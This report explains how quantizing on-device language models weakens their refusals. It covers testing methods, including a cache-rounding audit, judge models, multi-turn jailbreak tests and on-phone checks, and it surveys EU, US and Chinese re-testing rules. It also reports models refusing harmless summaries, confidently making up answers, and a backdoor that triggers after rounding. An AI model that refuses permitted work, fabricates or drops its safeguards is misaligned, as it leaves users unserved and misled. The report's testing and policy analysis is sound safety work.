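Xu and colleagues presented a different kind of shortcut at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, as a "35-minute audit". It covers damage from rounding the key-value cache rather than the weights, and has four steps:

1. The tester rounds the cache of one layer at a time, leaves the others at 16 bits, and gives each version at least 50 prompts. The layer whose rounding turns the most refusals into compliance is the critical one.
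2. The tester counts how many layers lose more than 10 percent and more than 20 percent of refusals on their own. Four or more above 20 percent suggest that the damage is widespread.
3. At the critical layer, the tester uses 20 prompts to compare one scale shared by all channels with a separate scale for each.
4. The results determine the repair.

The third step calculates the per-channel reduction, which is 1 minus the ratio of the loss rate with separate scales to the loss rate with a shared scale. If the model loses 12 of 20 refusals with a shared scale and 3 with separate scales, the reduction is 1 − 3/12, or 75 percent. Above 70 percent, Xu and colleagues recommend a separate scale for every 64 channels, plus 16-bit storage for the critical layers if the damage is widespread. Below 30 percent, they recommend only the 16-bit storage. Between 30 and 70 percent, they recommend a combination.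 With so few prompts, one changed reply can move the result across a boundary, so they advise adding prompts when the uncertainty interval includes 30 or 70 percent.

The audit takes 35 minutes per build on a server's graphics processor, so 12 builds would take about seven hours. It also requires access to the model's layers. The audit is designed to choose a repair for the cache, so the vendor still needs the paired test to learn whether the finished product refuses.

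### What automatic tests miss

In Kaya's study, the judge's labels matched the hand labels on 78 to 90 percent of replies, depending on the model. The judge undercounted harm for Qwen 2.5 3B, labeling 21.1 percent of replies harmful, compared with 38.3 percent in the hand labels. Across the three models, the two sets of labels disagreed on 27.9 percent of the replies that reached the 128-token limit and 12.9 percent of those that ended sooner. Tripling the limit for every reply would triple the cost, so a vendor could continue only the replies that reach 128 tokens.

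Hand labels also give imprecise estimates when they cover only a sample. For Qwen, the judge rated neither reply harmful in 393 pairs, and Kaya read 25 of them. Each of those 25 represented about 16 prompts, so one pair with only one harmful reply moved the estimated shift by nearly 3 points. The best way to narrow the interval is to read more of the pairs the judge rated the same.

Judges may also favor models from their own company. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge and checked its ratings of 150 replies with GPT-4o. Both judges rated 40 percent of Claude 4.5 Opus's replies safe, but Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 26 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's replies safe, while GPT-4o rated only 18 percent safe. If the check included 50 replies from each model, which would fit the percentages, the gap is four replies, which is weak evidence of favoritism. A constant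 bias would also partly cancel out in a paired test.

Small models cause another kind of error because their replies are often poor. Wang and colleagues point out that automatic judges can miss harm that a person would recognize when the text is repetitive or garbled. When asked for ways to hurt people, one TinyLlama model repeated phrases about using a sharp object. The reply gave no useful instructions, but a parent would not want a toy to say it.

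Most of these tests consist of one request and one reply. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen 2.5 7B lost 75 percent of its refusals in Xu's multi-turn tests, where the user gradually gained the model's trust, changed the subject or set up a role-play. Mistral 7B lost none, although it had lost 15 percent in the single-turn test, so damage in one setting doesn't reliably predict damage in the other. Multi-turn tests are slow on a phone because a ten-turn conversation takes at least ten times as long as a single reply, and the model writes more slowly as the conversation grows. Running 870 such conversations would take one phone more than 20 hours, so most vendors would have to test only a few builds or run far fewer conversations.

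Safety results in other languages can be misleadingly good. Wang and colleagues found that small models rarely gave harmful answers to jailbreaks in languages with little training data, mainly because they didn't understand the prompts. The next version of such a model may understand them, so the judge should label nonsense separately from refusals, and the vendor should treat a language with many nonsense replies as untested. Having native speakers refine the red teaming, as Apple does, is expensive but would catch mistakes that a translated prompt set can't.

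Speech-recognition software may mishear a spoken request, especially from someone with an unusual accent or in a noisy room, and the model then answers different words from those in the written test. Apple's published voice results measure how natural the speech sounds and how good the dictation is, but not how often a misheard request leads to a harmful answer. Testing this requires playing recorded requests to the device in conditions like those at home.

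Standard test sets contain requests that an adult might make with bad intentions, but a curious child may ask where the matches are. The testers who exposed problems with Kumma, the talking teddy bear, held long conversations with it on subjects a child might raise. A toy maker needs prompts that reflect what children ask and how they ask it, and a definition of failure that includes answers that are unsafe for a child even if they are safe for an adult.

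### Running the tests on real handsets

Most of the testing could move to servers if a phone and a server gave the same answers. Shekar and colleagues ran the same 8-bit model file on both and asked it 180 knowledge, math and programming questions. The phone answered 70 correctly and the server 73. They got the same pass or fail on 171 questions, and of the other nine, the phone passed three and the server six. The results differed on 5 percent of the questions even though the weights were identical and nothing was random. Shekar's group attributes this to the two processors doing the same arithmetic in a different order.

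A vendor could therefore screen builds on a server and repeat a smaller test on each type of phone. But the evidence for this is thin. It comes from one phone and one small model, and none of the questions tested refusals. Phones with special AI chips may use different software and number formats from the server, so their results may differ more from the server's.

Shekar's system, Nexus, sends tests to the phone as jobs. Each job specifies a model, a list of prompts and, optionally, the expected answers. The phone downloads the model, verifies the file, runs the prompts and sends back the answers, along with the speed and battery temperature. "Safe" in the paper's title mostly means that the model won't overload the device. The researchers report that, in an early experiment, running Llama 2 7B on a Samsung phone with 8 gigabytes of memory damaged the processor and motherboard beyond repair.

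Phones should also be tested as people ordinarily use them, with other apps open. In that state, the POCO F6 had less than 3 gigabytes of free memory, and Nexus refused to load a model that needed about 2.5 gigabytes with a margin for the system. If a product switches to a smaller model or a shorter context when memory is low, a test on a freshly restarted phone would miss the version that many customers get.

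### How outsiders test a closed model

Anyone with a supported device can write a small app that sends prompts to Apple's model. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the model this way on a laptop. They asked it and three open models of similar size 110 questions with a false premise, such as one about a property of something that doesn't exist. Apple's model confidently made up an answer to 69 percent of them, compared with 26 percent for Gemma 3 4B, 13 percent for Llama 3.2 3B and 7 percent for Ministral 3B.

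Apple's model also refused to summarize 57 of 310 harmless texts, or 18 percent, while the other three refused none. Switching to Apple's more permissive guardrail setting changed 1 result in 304, so the setting, which developers can adjust, did not cause the refusals. When the model did write a summary, it stuck to the source text more often than the other models did.

The comparison isn't entirely even, because Apple's model had to answer in a fixed structure, which can suppress its reasoning. The other models ran on servers and answered in free text. Pandey and colleagues did not record which operating system build they used, so the exact version of Apple's model they tested is unknown. Like AI Forensics, they could not compare it with the uncompressed model.

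An app maker can use the same access to reduce wrong answers. Pandey's group asked the model each question several times and withheld the answer when the replies disagreed. Confident made-up answers fell from 75 to 3 percent, and accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 43 to 83 percent. This method uses several times as much computing and battery power and leaves more questions unanswered.

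Google offers similar access on Android. InfoQ's *Android GenAI Prompt API Enables Natural Language Requests with Gemini Nano* (2025) describes an interface that lets apps send their own text and images to Gemini Nano. Google limits how many requests each app can make in a short period, and the phone returns a "busy" error when an app exceeds the limit, so a large test has to run slowly or on several phones. Testers can record the model version with their results.

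For open models, Anthony Ozerov, a PhD student in statistics at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed continuous public testing of the quantized and fine-tuned versions that people upload to Hugging Face. In his proposal on Manifund, a funding website, he asks for about $5,000 to buy a computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. So far this is a plan without results, but a vendor could use such a service to avoid downloading a bad copy, provided the vendor ships exactly the file the service tested.

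### Benchmarks and certificates

As of 2026, there appears to be no certification scheme for the refusals or honesty of on-device language models. Shekar and colleagues describe two benchmarks designed for phones, MELT and MobileAIBench, as measuring speed, memory, energy use and accuracy. These benchmarks can help a vendor choose a model that a phone can run, but they don't set a safety standard that a finished product must meet.

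AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, is the closest thing to a shared safety test. It covers hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. MLCommons keeps some prompts in reserve and has never shown them to any model, so developers can't train on them. Testing a closed model with secret prompts creates a problem of trust, because the developer doesn't want to share the weights and the tester doesn't want to share the prompts.

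*Double Blind Evals* (2026) demonstrates a way around this. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was tested on the reserve prompts inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a server designed to keep each side's data hidden from the other. That model runs in data centers. A server enclave could also be used to test the weights that a vendor ships in a phone, but the results wouldn't cover the phone's own chip, software and filters. Testing on the phone itself would cover these but might expose the prompts.

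Any future certificate would have to specify which build it covers. The imaginary vendor has 12 builds, and a certificate for one would be only indirect evidence about the other 11.

### Monitoring after the sale

A company that runs a model on its servers can search its logs for harmful answers, subject to its privacy rules. When the conversation stays on the device, there may be no logs to search. Wang and colleagues note that this makes misuse much harder to trace. Apple says it uses user feedback to help monitor its AI tools. Such feedback is useful for catching bad summaries and unwanted refusals, but much less useful for catching harmful help, because a person who asked for that help and got it has no reason to complain.

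A vendor can collect counts without collecting conversations. Suppose it wants to know what share of phones had a model refuse at least one request this week. Each phone flips a virtual coin. On heads it reports the truth, and on tails it reports "yes" or "no" at random. If the true share is *p*, the share of "yes" reports will be 0.25 + 0.5*p*, so 27 percent "yes" means that *p* is 4 percent. With 100,000 phones the estimate is accurate to about half a point, yet no single report reveals what happened on that phone. A count like this would quickly expose an update that made an app refuse everything, but it would expose harmful answers only if a guard model on the phone could recognize them.

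Ordinary performance data can't replace safety testing. Xu's group tested a setup in which a small model drafts tokens and Qwen checks them. Rounding Qwen's cache to 4 bits cut the refusal rate from 63.2 percent to zero. Speed and the share of accepted drafts stayed within a plausible range, so an engineer monitoring only those measures would have had no reason to check the replies.

A vendor could also send test prompts to customers' devices, with their consent, much as Nexus sends jobs to phones. It would learn how the installed build responds without reading anyone's messages. For standard builds, the vendor could learn the same thing from company phones running every supported software version, without putting harmful text on customers' devices. Remote tests would be most valuable for a model that a phone has adapted to its owner, since no copy of that build exists anywhere else. But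 such a model might repeat parts of the owner's messages in its replies. The phone would then have to label the replies itself and send back only the labels, so the vendor would rely on a judge model small enough to run on a phone.

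## Who has to re-test a modified model

A vendor can afford much of this testing, but few laws require it. AI laws mostly apply to companies that train very large models, and product laws mostly to companies that sell physically dangerous products. A compressed, lightly tuned model in an ordinary gadget can be subject to neither.

In a hypothetical case, a base developer releases an open model with 3 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens. A tablet maker rounds the weights to 4 bits each, fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens and builds it into a family tablet. Another company sells a homework app that sends children's questions to the tablet's model. All three companies do business in the European Union, which has the most detailed rules.

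### What the base developer owes

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. The provider is normally the company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model that generates language as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. For most language models, a simple formula estimates that number:

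operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

The imaginary model took 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²³ operations, so it counts. Other models small enough for a phone fall on either side of the line. Among the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion weights falls below it at 7.5 × 10²² operations, while one with only 600 million weights falls above it at 1.3 × 10²³ because its developer trained it on far more text. The line is only an indication, so an unusually capable model below it can still count.

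According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build the model into their products, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

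None of this requires an ordinary provider to make its model refuse anything. The file for regulators must include the results of the developer's evaluations, but the FAQ's list of what product makers must receive does not mention them. That list covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications and data. A tablet maker might therefore never see the refusal rates it would need for comparison.

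The tablet maker in this example may not be entitled even to that, because providers of free, open-source models are exempt from both kinds of documentation. The exemption applies only if the license is truly open, and the European Commission gives a limit on the number of users as an example of a disqualifying term. Meta's Llama licenses contain such a limit, requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission.

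Once a model has "systemic risk", the Act requires its provider to run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The imaginary model took about 1.8% of that.

The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its reach. The Decoder reports that AI Forensics considers Apple's on-device model general-purpose and thinks its reach could qualify it as a systemic risk. Apple's own figures support the general-purpose claim, since training 3 billion weights on 14 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. The model would count as a systemic risk only if the Commission designated it. AI Forensics also says Apple benefits from the two-year transition period. Apple's 2026 models probably would not if they came from new pretraining runs, because the Commission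 treats a model's life as beginning at the start of its main pretraining run.

### One third of the original training

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model, as the tablet maker did, becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

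| Training | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| One-third threshold | 3.3 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Tablet maker's fine-tuning | 10 million | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Ten short examples, repeated a few times | 10,000 | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |

The tablet maker's fine-tuning uses about 330,000 times less computation than the threshold. Rounding adds almost none, because methods such as GPTQ and AWQ involve no training. If the tablet maker couldn't find out or estimate how much computation was used to train the original model, the threshold would be a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. Its fine-tuning would be far below those too.

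Even a company that crossed the threshold would have to document only its own modification, unless the original model had systemic risk. In that case, the modified model would also count as having systemic risk, and the company would have to assess and reduce the model's risks.

The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to whether it still refuses harmful requests. Repeating the ten-example attack by Qi and colleagues on the imaginary model would take less than one 300-millionth of the computation needed to reach the one-third threshold. Apple made a much larger change when it retrained its phone model on a tenth of its data, but an outside company that did the same to someone else's model would also stay below the threshold.

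The Commission chose this measure partly because companies can estimate computation without running any tests. A low threshold would also burden every small firm that adapts an open model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and expects more to do so as companies spend more on them. The rule mainly determines who must keep documents about a model. It was not designed to detect whether a modified model has stopped refusing harmful requests, so another rule would have to require a test for that.

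Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose measuring behavior instead. Their study for the Commission's research service, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, suggests comparing the original and modified models' abilities or their answers to individual questions. Where that costs too much, regulators could use measures such as the amount of computation or data, once experiments had shown how well these predict changes in behavior.

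A behavioral test could catch a bad rounded build even if making it used no training computation. The test would need a carefully chosen threshold, and Pacchiardi's group leaves that choice to policymakers. Kaya's 8-bit builds changed the safety label on up to 10 percent of prompts without a clear change in the overall rate, so a rule that counted only changed answers could treat a harmless build as a new model. Testing only general ability could miss a build that had stopped refusing harmful requests.

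### Whether a compressed version is the same model

Who has to re-test a compressed model depends partly on who compressed it. The European Commission lists distillation and quantization among the techniques a provider may use while developing a model, and it treats everything the provider does after the main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A base developer that releases its own 4-bit version therefore hasn't created a new model, though it must keep any required documentation up to date. If the tablet maker quantizes the model, the one-third rule applies instead.

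Distillation is harder to classify. A student model that starts as a copy of the original and then learns from a larger teacher can easily be treated as part of the original's lifecycle. But a student with its own large pretraining run looks like a separate model, because the Commission says a model's lifecycle begins with such a run. The guidelines don't settle whether the student is a separate model when one company trains both teacher and student.

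They are clearer about which computation counts toward the systemic-risk threshold. A developer can leave out the computation used to train a teacher for distillation, but must include the computation used to train any weights the student inherits. The developer of a pruned model must therefore count the training of the larger original, while a student that starts from random weights has no inherited training to count. The developer must also count the computation used to generate synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible.

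That last item can be large. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, a third as many as training on it. If a teacher that uses 100 billion weights per token generated a trillion tokens, this would take 2 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than the imaginary model's entire training. Even so, a small student can learn from a systemic-risk teacher and remain far below 10²⁵ operations.

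The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to requiring tests of each version. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act. The chapter never mentions quantization or distillation, but its definition of a model includes versions with different tuning, tools or safety measures. Risk assessments must cover widely used versions, which would presumably include a compressed version on millions of phones.

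Signatories must describe the versions they sell and explain how the risks differ between them. If a deliberate change seriously undermines the case that a model's risks are acceptable, they must finish a full new assessment before releasing the change. They must also make their safety measures withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. For an open model, this last requirement comes closest to a duty to anticipate what vendors will do.

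An exemption in the code could let a company release a model with weakened safety behavior without outside evaluation. The exemption applies if the version is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. To qualify, the version must score no higher than the assessed model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and have no known difference that could foreseeably raise the risk. Compression usually lowers ability, so a compressed version would often meet the first condition. It might also meet the second because nobody had tested its refusals. A regulator could reply that published results make weakened refusals foreseeable, at least for compression formats that have caused them before.

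The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers with the most advanced models. Neither the tablet maker nor the developer of its base model is among them, and Apple has not signed the code.

### European rules for the finished product

A different part of EU law applies once the model is built into a product for sale. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the provider of a model and the provider of the AI system built on it can be different companies, each with its own duties. The tablet maker is therefore responsible for its product, though not for the model.

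| EU rule | Applies from | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | December 2024 | Analyze the product's risks before selling it |
| AI Act, chatbot disclosure | 2 August 2026 | Tell users that they are talking to AI |
| AI Act, ban on sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery | 2 December 2026 | Put reasonable safeguards in the system |
| Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | Compensate people whom a defective product harms |
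| Cyber Resilience Act | September 2026 for reporting, December 2027 for most duties | Keep the product secure and fix vulnerabilities |
| AI Act, high-risk uses such as education and hiring | 2 December 2027 | Assess the system before sale and after major changes |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | The same, as part of the product's safety assessment |
| Toy Safety Regulation | August 2030 | Assess risks to children, including their mental health |

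The General Product Safety Regulation is the best current basis for requiring a test of the model as shipped. It covers consumer products where more specific EU safety rules don't apply, and a proper risk analysis of a talking device should include what it might tell a child. But the regulation doesn't specify test prompts or a minimum refusal rate, so the tablet maker decides how thorough to be unless a regulator objects.

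The new ban is narrower but more direct. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* says it also covers general-purpose generators whose providers fail to put reasonable safeguards in place. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) says it applies to images, video and audio. If the tablet also had an image generator that lost its refusals during compression, the tablet's maker could be in breach however little training the company had done. A test of the original generator would be weak evidence that the tablet's safeguards were reasonable.

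The high-risk rules would require much more, but the EU has postponed them. If schools used the homework app to grade pupils, the app company would probably fall under these rules from December 2027. It would have to show that its system was accurate and robust, even though it cannot change the model and may not know when the tablet maker updates it. The Act requires suppliers of such systems to share the necessary information under a written agreement, but exempts some open-source components.

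A later change can trigger another assessment if it is a "substantial modification". Pacchiardi and colleagues quote the Act's definition of this as an unplanned change that affects compliance or gives the system a new purpose. The Act's recitals list a change of operating system as one that may affect compliance. A company can avoid repeating the assessment for changes it planned and covered in the first one. The app company could do this for several known builds of the model, but would struggle to do it for next year's builds.

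CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that a system can also become high-risk when someone uses it for a new purpose, and that companies other than its provider can make such changes. Mayer Brown describes draft Commission guidance under which a system's classification depends heavily on how the provider describes it. If the tablet maker advertised its assistant for every purpose and did not rule out high-risk uses, the assistant would count as high-risk, so the wording of the manual could affect the maker's testing duties more than the choice between 4 and 8 bits.

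Toys remain under the AI Act's full high-risk framework, but not every talking toy is high-risk. The AI must be a safety component or itself a regulated product, and the product must require an outside safety assessment. The amendments also narrowed "safety component" to exclude functions that merely assist users and create no health or safety risk if they fail. A toy maker might argue that this exclusion covers a chatbot in a teddy bear, but Kumma's advice about matches suggests that such a chatbot can create a safety risk when it fails.

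The Cyber Resilience Act is about security, so a model that explains how to start a fire would not normally violate it. A model sabotaged to misbehave after its weights are rounded might, because manufacturers have to check the components they take from others. The Act also puts internet-connected talking toys in a stricter class, and their makers need an outside assessment unless they follow recognized standards. A talking toy with no data connection would fall outside the Act.

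### Who pays when the build causes harm

The Product Liability Directive gives the tablet maker a financial reason to test, though it doesn't require anyone to. It treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it.

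The tablet maker is liable as the manufacturer of the finished product. The base developer can also be liable if its model was a defective component, unless it supplied the model free and outside any commercial activity. The base developer can defend itself by showing that the defect came from the tablet's design. Testing the original model and the tablet's build on the same dangerous requests would give either company useful evidence. If the original refused the requests and the tablet's build answered them, the base developer would have a much better defense.

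The directive also treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then puts it back on the market, as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that a "new provider" under the AI Act should always be a "new manufacturer" under the directive, and vice versa. This would be simpler for companies. Hacker and Holweg would consider both the computation used and whether the modification introduces or increases risks.

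That second question matters a lot for compressed models, because if courts borrowed only the one-third threshold, almost no vendor would count as substantially modifying a model. The distinction matters less for a tablet maker, which is liable for the finished product anyway, than it would for a company that sells compressed models as software.

Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping a copy of the base model so that testers can trace the source of a harmful answer. If the base model doesn't produce that answer under standard conditions, they consider it reasonable to blame the customization. This works when the two models differ consistently, but one differing reply is weak evidence, so the companies would have to test many similar requests before either could fairly blame the other.

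Liability also leaves gaps. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. A summary that wrongly attributes the positive medical test to a gay client might hurt that person badly without causing any of these harms. Compensation also often comes years after the harm, when the build may no longer exist, so a vendor that wants to defend itself should keep the exact file it shipped.

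### United States

California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, almost certainly does not apply to the tablet. It covers developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, about 550 times as many as the imaginary model. These developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. That could make a large laboratory re-examine its own modified models, but the requirement does not apply to a company that rounds the weights of a small model.

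California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, regulates the product rather than the training. The company that offers the chatbot must have a procedure for conversations about suicide and take extra precautions with minors. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law excludes ordinary voice assistants on stand-alone devices, such as a speaker that sets timers, if they don't maintain a relationship with the user or tend to provoke emotional responses. A toy bear that remembers what a child confides in it probably isn't exempt.

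The law has no separate rule for compressed models and doesn't need one. If rounding made the bear mishandle a conversation about suicide, the bear's maker would have to fix it, whatever the base developer's tests had found. A California bill introduced in January 2026 proposed going much further, with a four-year ban on selling toys that contain companion chatbots.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in any industry. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC said that the model worked properly only on academic writing and was 53 percent accurate in tests on general text. A vendor that advertised its assistant as "safety-tested" when only the 16-bit version had passed would risk similar action. But the FTC would have a much weaker case against a vendor that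 made no safety claims.

American courts are still deciding how product liability applies to chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product-liability claims against Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge also let her argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no verdict on either point.

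American law generally holds a component maker responsible if the component itself was defective, or if the maker played a substantial part in building it into a product that became defective as a result. A base developer that only posts its weights online is in a better legal position than one whose engineers help a tablet maker compress them. This could discourage developers from giving small vendors the help they need. In California, a 2025 law, AB 316, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by saying that the AI caused the harm on its own.

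### China

China has the most explicit testing rules of the three. Measures in force since August 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public and could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The measures don't exempt models that run on a device. Phone makers including Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo have registered their own models.

A 2024 technical document, which later became the basis of a national standard, requires a provider to have at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. A model that refused everything would fail, as would one that had stopped refusing many of the questions it should refuse.

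According to the document, providers should also repeat their own safety assessment after an important update to the model. None of the European or US laws described above puts this duty so plainly on the company that serves the user. It is less clear whether rounding a model to 4 bits counts as an important update, and a provider would have an incentive to decide that it doesn't, to avoid repeating the assessment.

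These tests measure something different from the refusals discussed elsewhere in the compression debate. The questions cover discrimination, illegal commercial practices and political content that the Chinese government prohibits. A high score would be weak evidence that a model refuses to help a teenager hurt themselves. The useful part for other countries is the method, which sets fixed limits in both directions and requires a new test after major changes.

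### What licenses and developer terms require

Contracts could fill some of the gaps in the law, but most model licenses protect the base developer. Google released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets a tablet maker modify and sell the model. The license requires the tablet maker to mark the files it changed and include a copy of the license, but not to test anything. Google gives no warranty that the model will work safely.

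Earlier Gemma models came with Google's own terms. Anyone who distributed a modified version had to pass on a list of prohibited uses, and a model trained on Gemma's outputs to imitate it also counted as a modified version. Those terms were stricter about distillation than the EU guidelines are. But they governed how people used the model, and a vendor could comply with all of them without testing whether the modified model still refused harmful requests.

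Meta's Llama license goes further in passing risk to the vendor, which has to compensate Meta for claims that others bring over its use of the model. Meta's acceptable-use policy also requires vendors to tell users about known dangers of their AI systems. Because this rule covers only known dangers, a vendor that never tests its build doesn't have to disclose the problems that testing would have found.

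Apple keeps control of the model. Its terms for the Foundation Models framework forbid apps from trying to get around the guardrails, and it advises developers to re-test their apps when it updates the model. By following that advice, the health app's developer would have found the problem but not a way to fix it.

Google's store rules for Android apps make developers responsible for offensive AI-generated content. Apps that generate content with AI must also let users report offensive material without leaving the app. A store could require evidence of a paired test, just as it requires a privacy notice, but neither Google's nor Apple's currently does.

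### Four candidates for the job

Base developers know the most about the model. They have the original version, its test prompts and staff trained to handle dangerous material, such as questions about biological weapons. A tablet maker should probably not have to write such questions. Base developers could also test the common compressed formats once and publish the results. If ten vendors used the same official 4-bit file, they could all rely on one careful test instead of each running a hurried one.

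A base developer can't test a build it has never seen. Vendors choose their own training data, system prompts and software, and anyone can download an open model without telling its developer. Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no method for predicting how far a given amount of fine-tuning would change a model's behavior, and they doubted that one would appear soon. Making base developers answer for every modification would therefore penalize them for changes they cannot predict, and some would stop releasing open models.

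Only the device maker is certain to have the exact build. It chose the format and the adapter, it earns money from the product, and it can delay the launch or issue a fix. It is also already responsible for the finished device under product law. Hacker and Holweg propose a similar division of testing, in which the base developer runs standard tests on the original model and the company that customizes it tests the result in its intended setting. Their table of customization methods runs from prompts to distillation and omits quantization, but the same reasoning applies to quantization.

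This answer works least well for small companies. A toy maker with twenty employees may not know what a chat template is, let alone how to detect a 3-point shift in refusals. With a launch date to meet, it also has a strong incentive to read a borderline result generously. The computing time for these tests is cheap, but the skilled judgment they require is expensive. If regulators put the duty on device makers, they would need to require base developers to provide a reference model, a set of prompts and the developers' own test results. EU law currently exempts many developers of open models from even the ordinary documentation requirements.

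An operating-system owner that supplies the model is well placed to re-test it. Apple trains, compresses and updates its own model, so nobody else could sensibly test the weights before release. One bad update can also affect thousands of apps on the same day. At the least, the owner could announce each new version early, publish refusal and over-refusal rates, and let apps keep the old model for a few months. Keeping two models would take up storage and might delay a safety fix, so a short overlap would be better than letting apps keep the old model indefinitely.

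The owner still doesn't know what every app uses the model for. A medical diary and a game for children need different tests, and letting the owner read users' conversations would give up the privacy that on-device models offer. If the owner approved apps in advance, it could also use safety as a reason to keep out competitors. The owner should probably be responsible only for the model and the guardrails it supplies. If the tablet maker supplied its own model, the company behind the operating system would have little more to test than the app store's rules require.

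Independent certifiers have no product to launch and could test different vendors' builds the same way. They could also keep their prompts secret, as MLCommons does with some of its own. Consumers can't run these tests before they buy a tablet, so a label from a competent outsider would be worth more to them than the vendor's assurance.

There are not yet enough outside organizations to evaluate models, and their methods differ. In 2025, the European Commission acknowledged that outside evaluation was still developing and that its methods might at first be inconsistent, and promised to take this into account. That concerned only a handful of very large models. Certifying every build of every device would be much more work, and a certificate would be outdated after the next update. Certifiers could do more good by spot-checking products already on sale, especially toys, and by checking vendors'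 own tests.

Ideally, the imaginary tablet's maker would test the build, using prompts and baseline results from the base developer. The app company would test its own use of the model, because only it knows what children will ask the app to do. An outside laboratory would check some of the results. Each company would do only the work it is able to do. But every company in a chain like this can blame another, so the law would still have to make one of them responsible for the finished build. The device maker is the natural choice, because it is the last company to change the weights and the one that decides to ship them.

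### Naming the version that someone tested

Whoever runs the test, the results are useful only if people know which version of the model it covered. Ferrara proposes that every evaluation record the precision and configuration of the model tested, and that rules such as the AI Act and SB 53 require evaluations to name the configuration that users receive. He calls this "a small, cheap, and specific ask", which seems fair because the vendor already has the information.

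Ferrara says that the usual precision labels understate compression by a factor of 3 to 14, but that range may simply be how much the models were compressed. Dividing 16 bits by the 5.2 and 1.1 bits per weight in his tests gives 3.1 and 14.5. Better labels would be useful either way.

Precision alone would not identify a build, so a useful record would also give a digital fingerprint of the weight file, the rounding method, the adapter, the chat template and system prompt, the cache format, the temperature, the software version and any guard model. A vendor could generate most of this automatically. A regulator or a parent with a complaint could then use the record to check whether the model in the device was the one tested.

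Ferrara also wants certification tests to include longer open-ended answers in several languages, because short refusal tests can miss stereotypes. This would cost more than a label, especially if people had to check the judge model's judgments. It would also do the most to change what vendors learn, because a company could satisfy the naming rule without testing the 4-bit model it shipped, as long as it accurately said that it had tested the 16-bit version.
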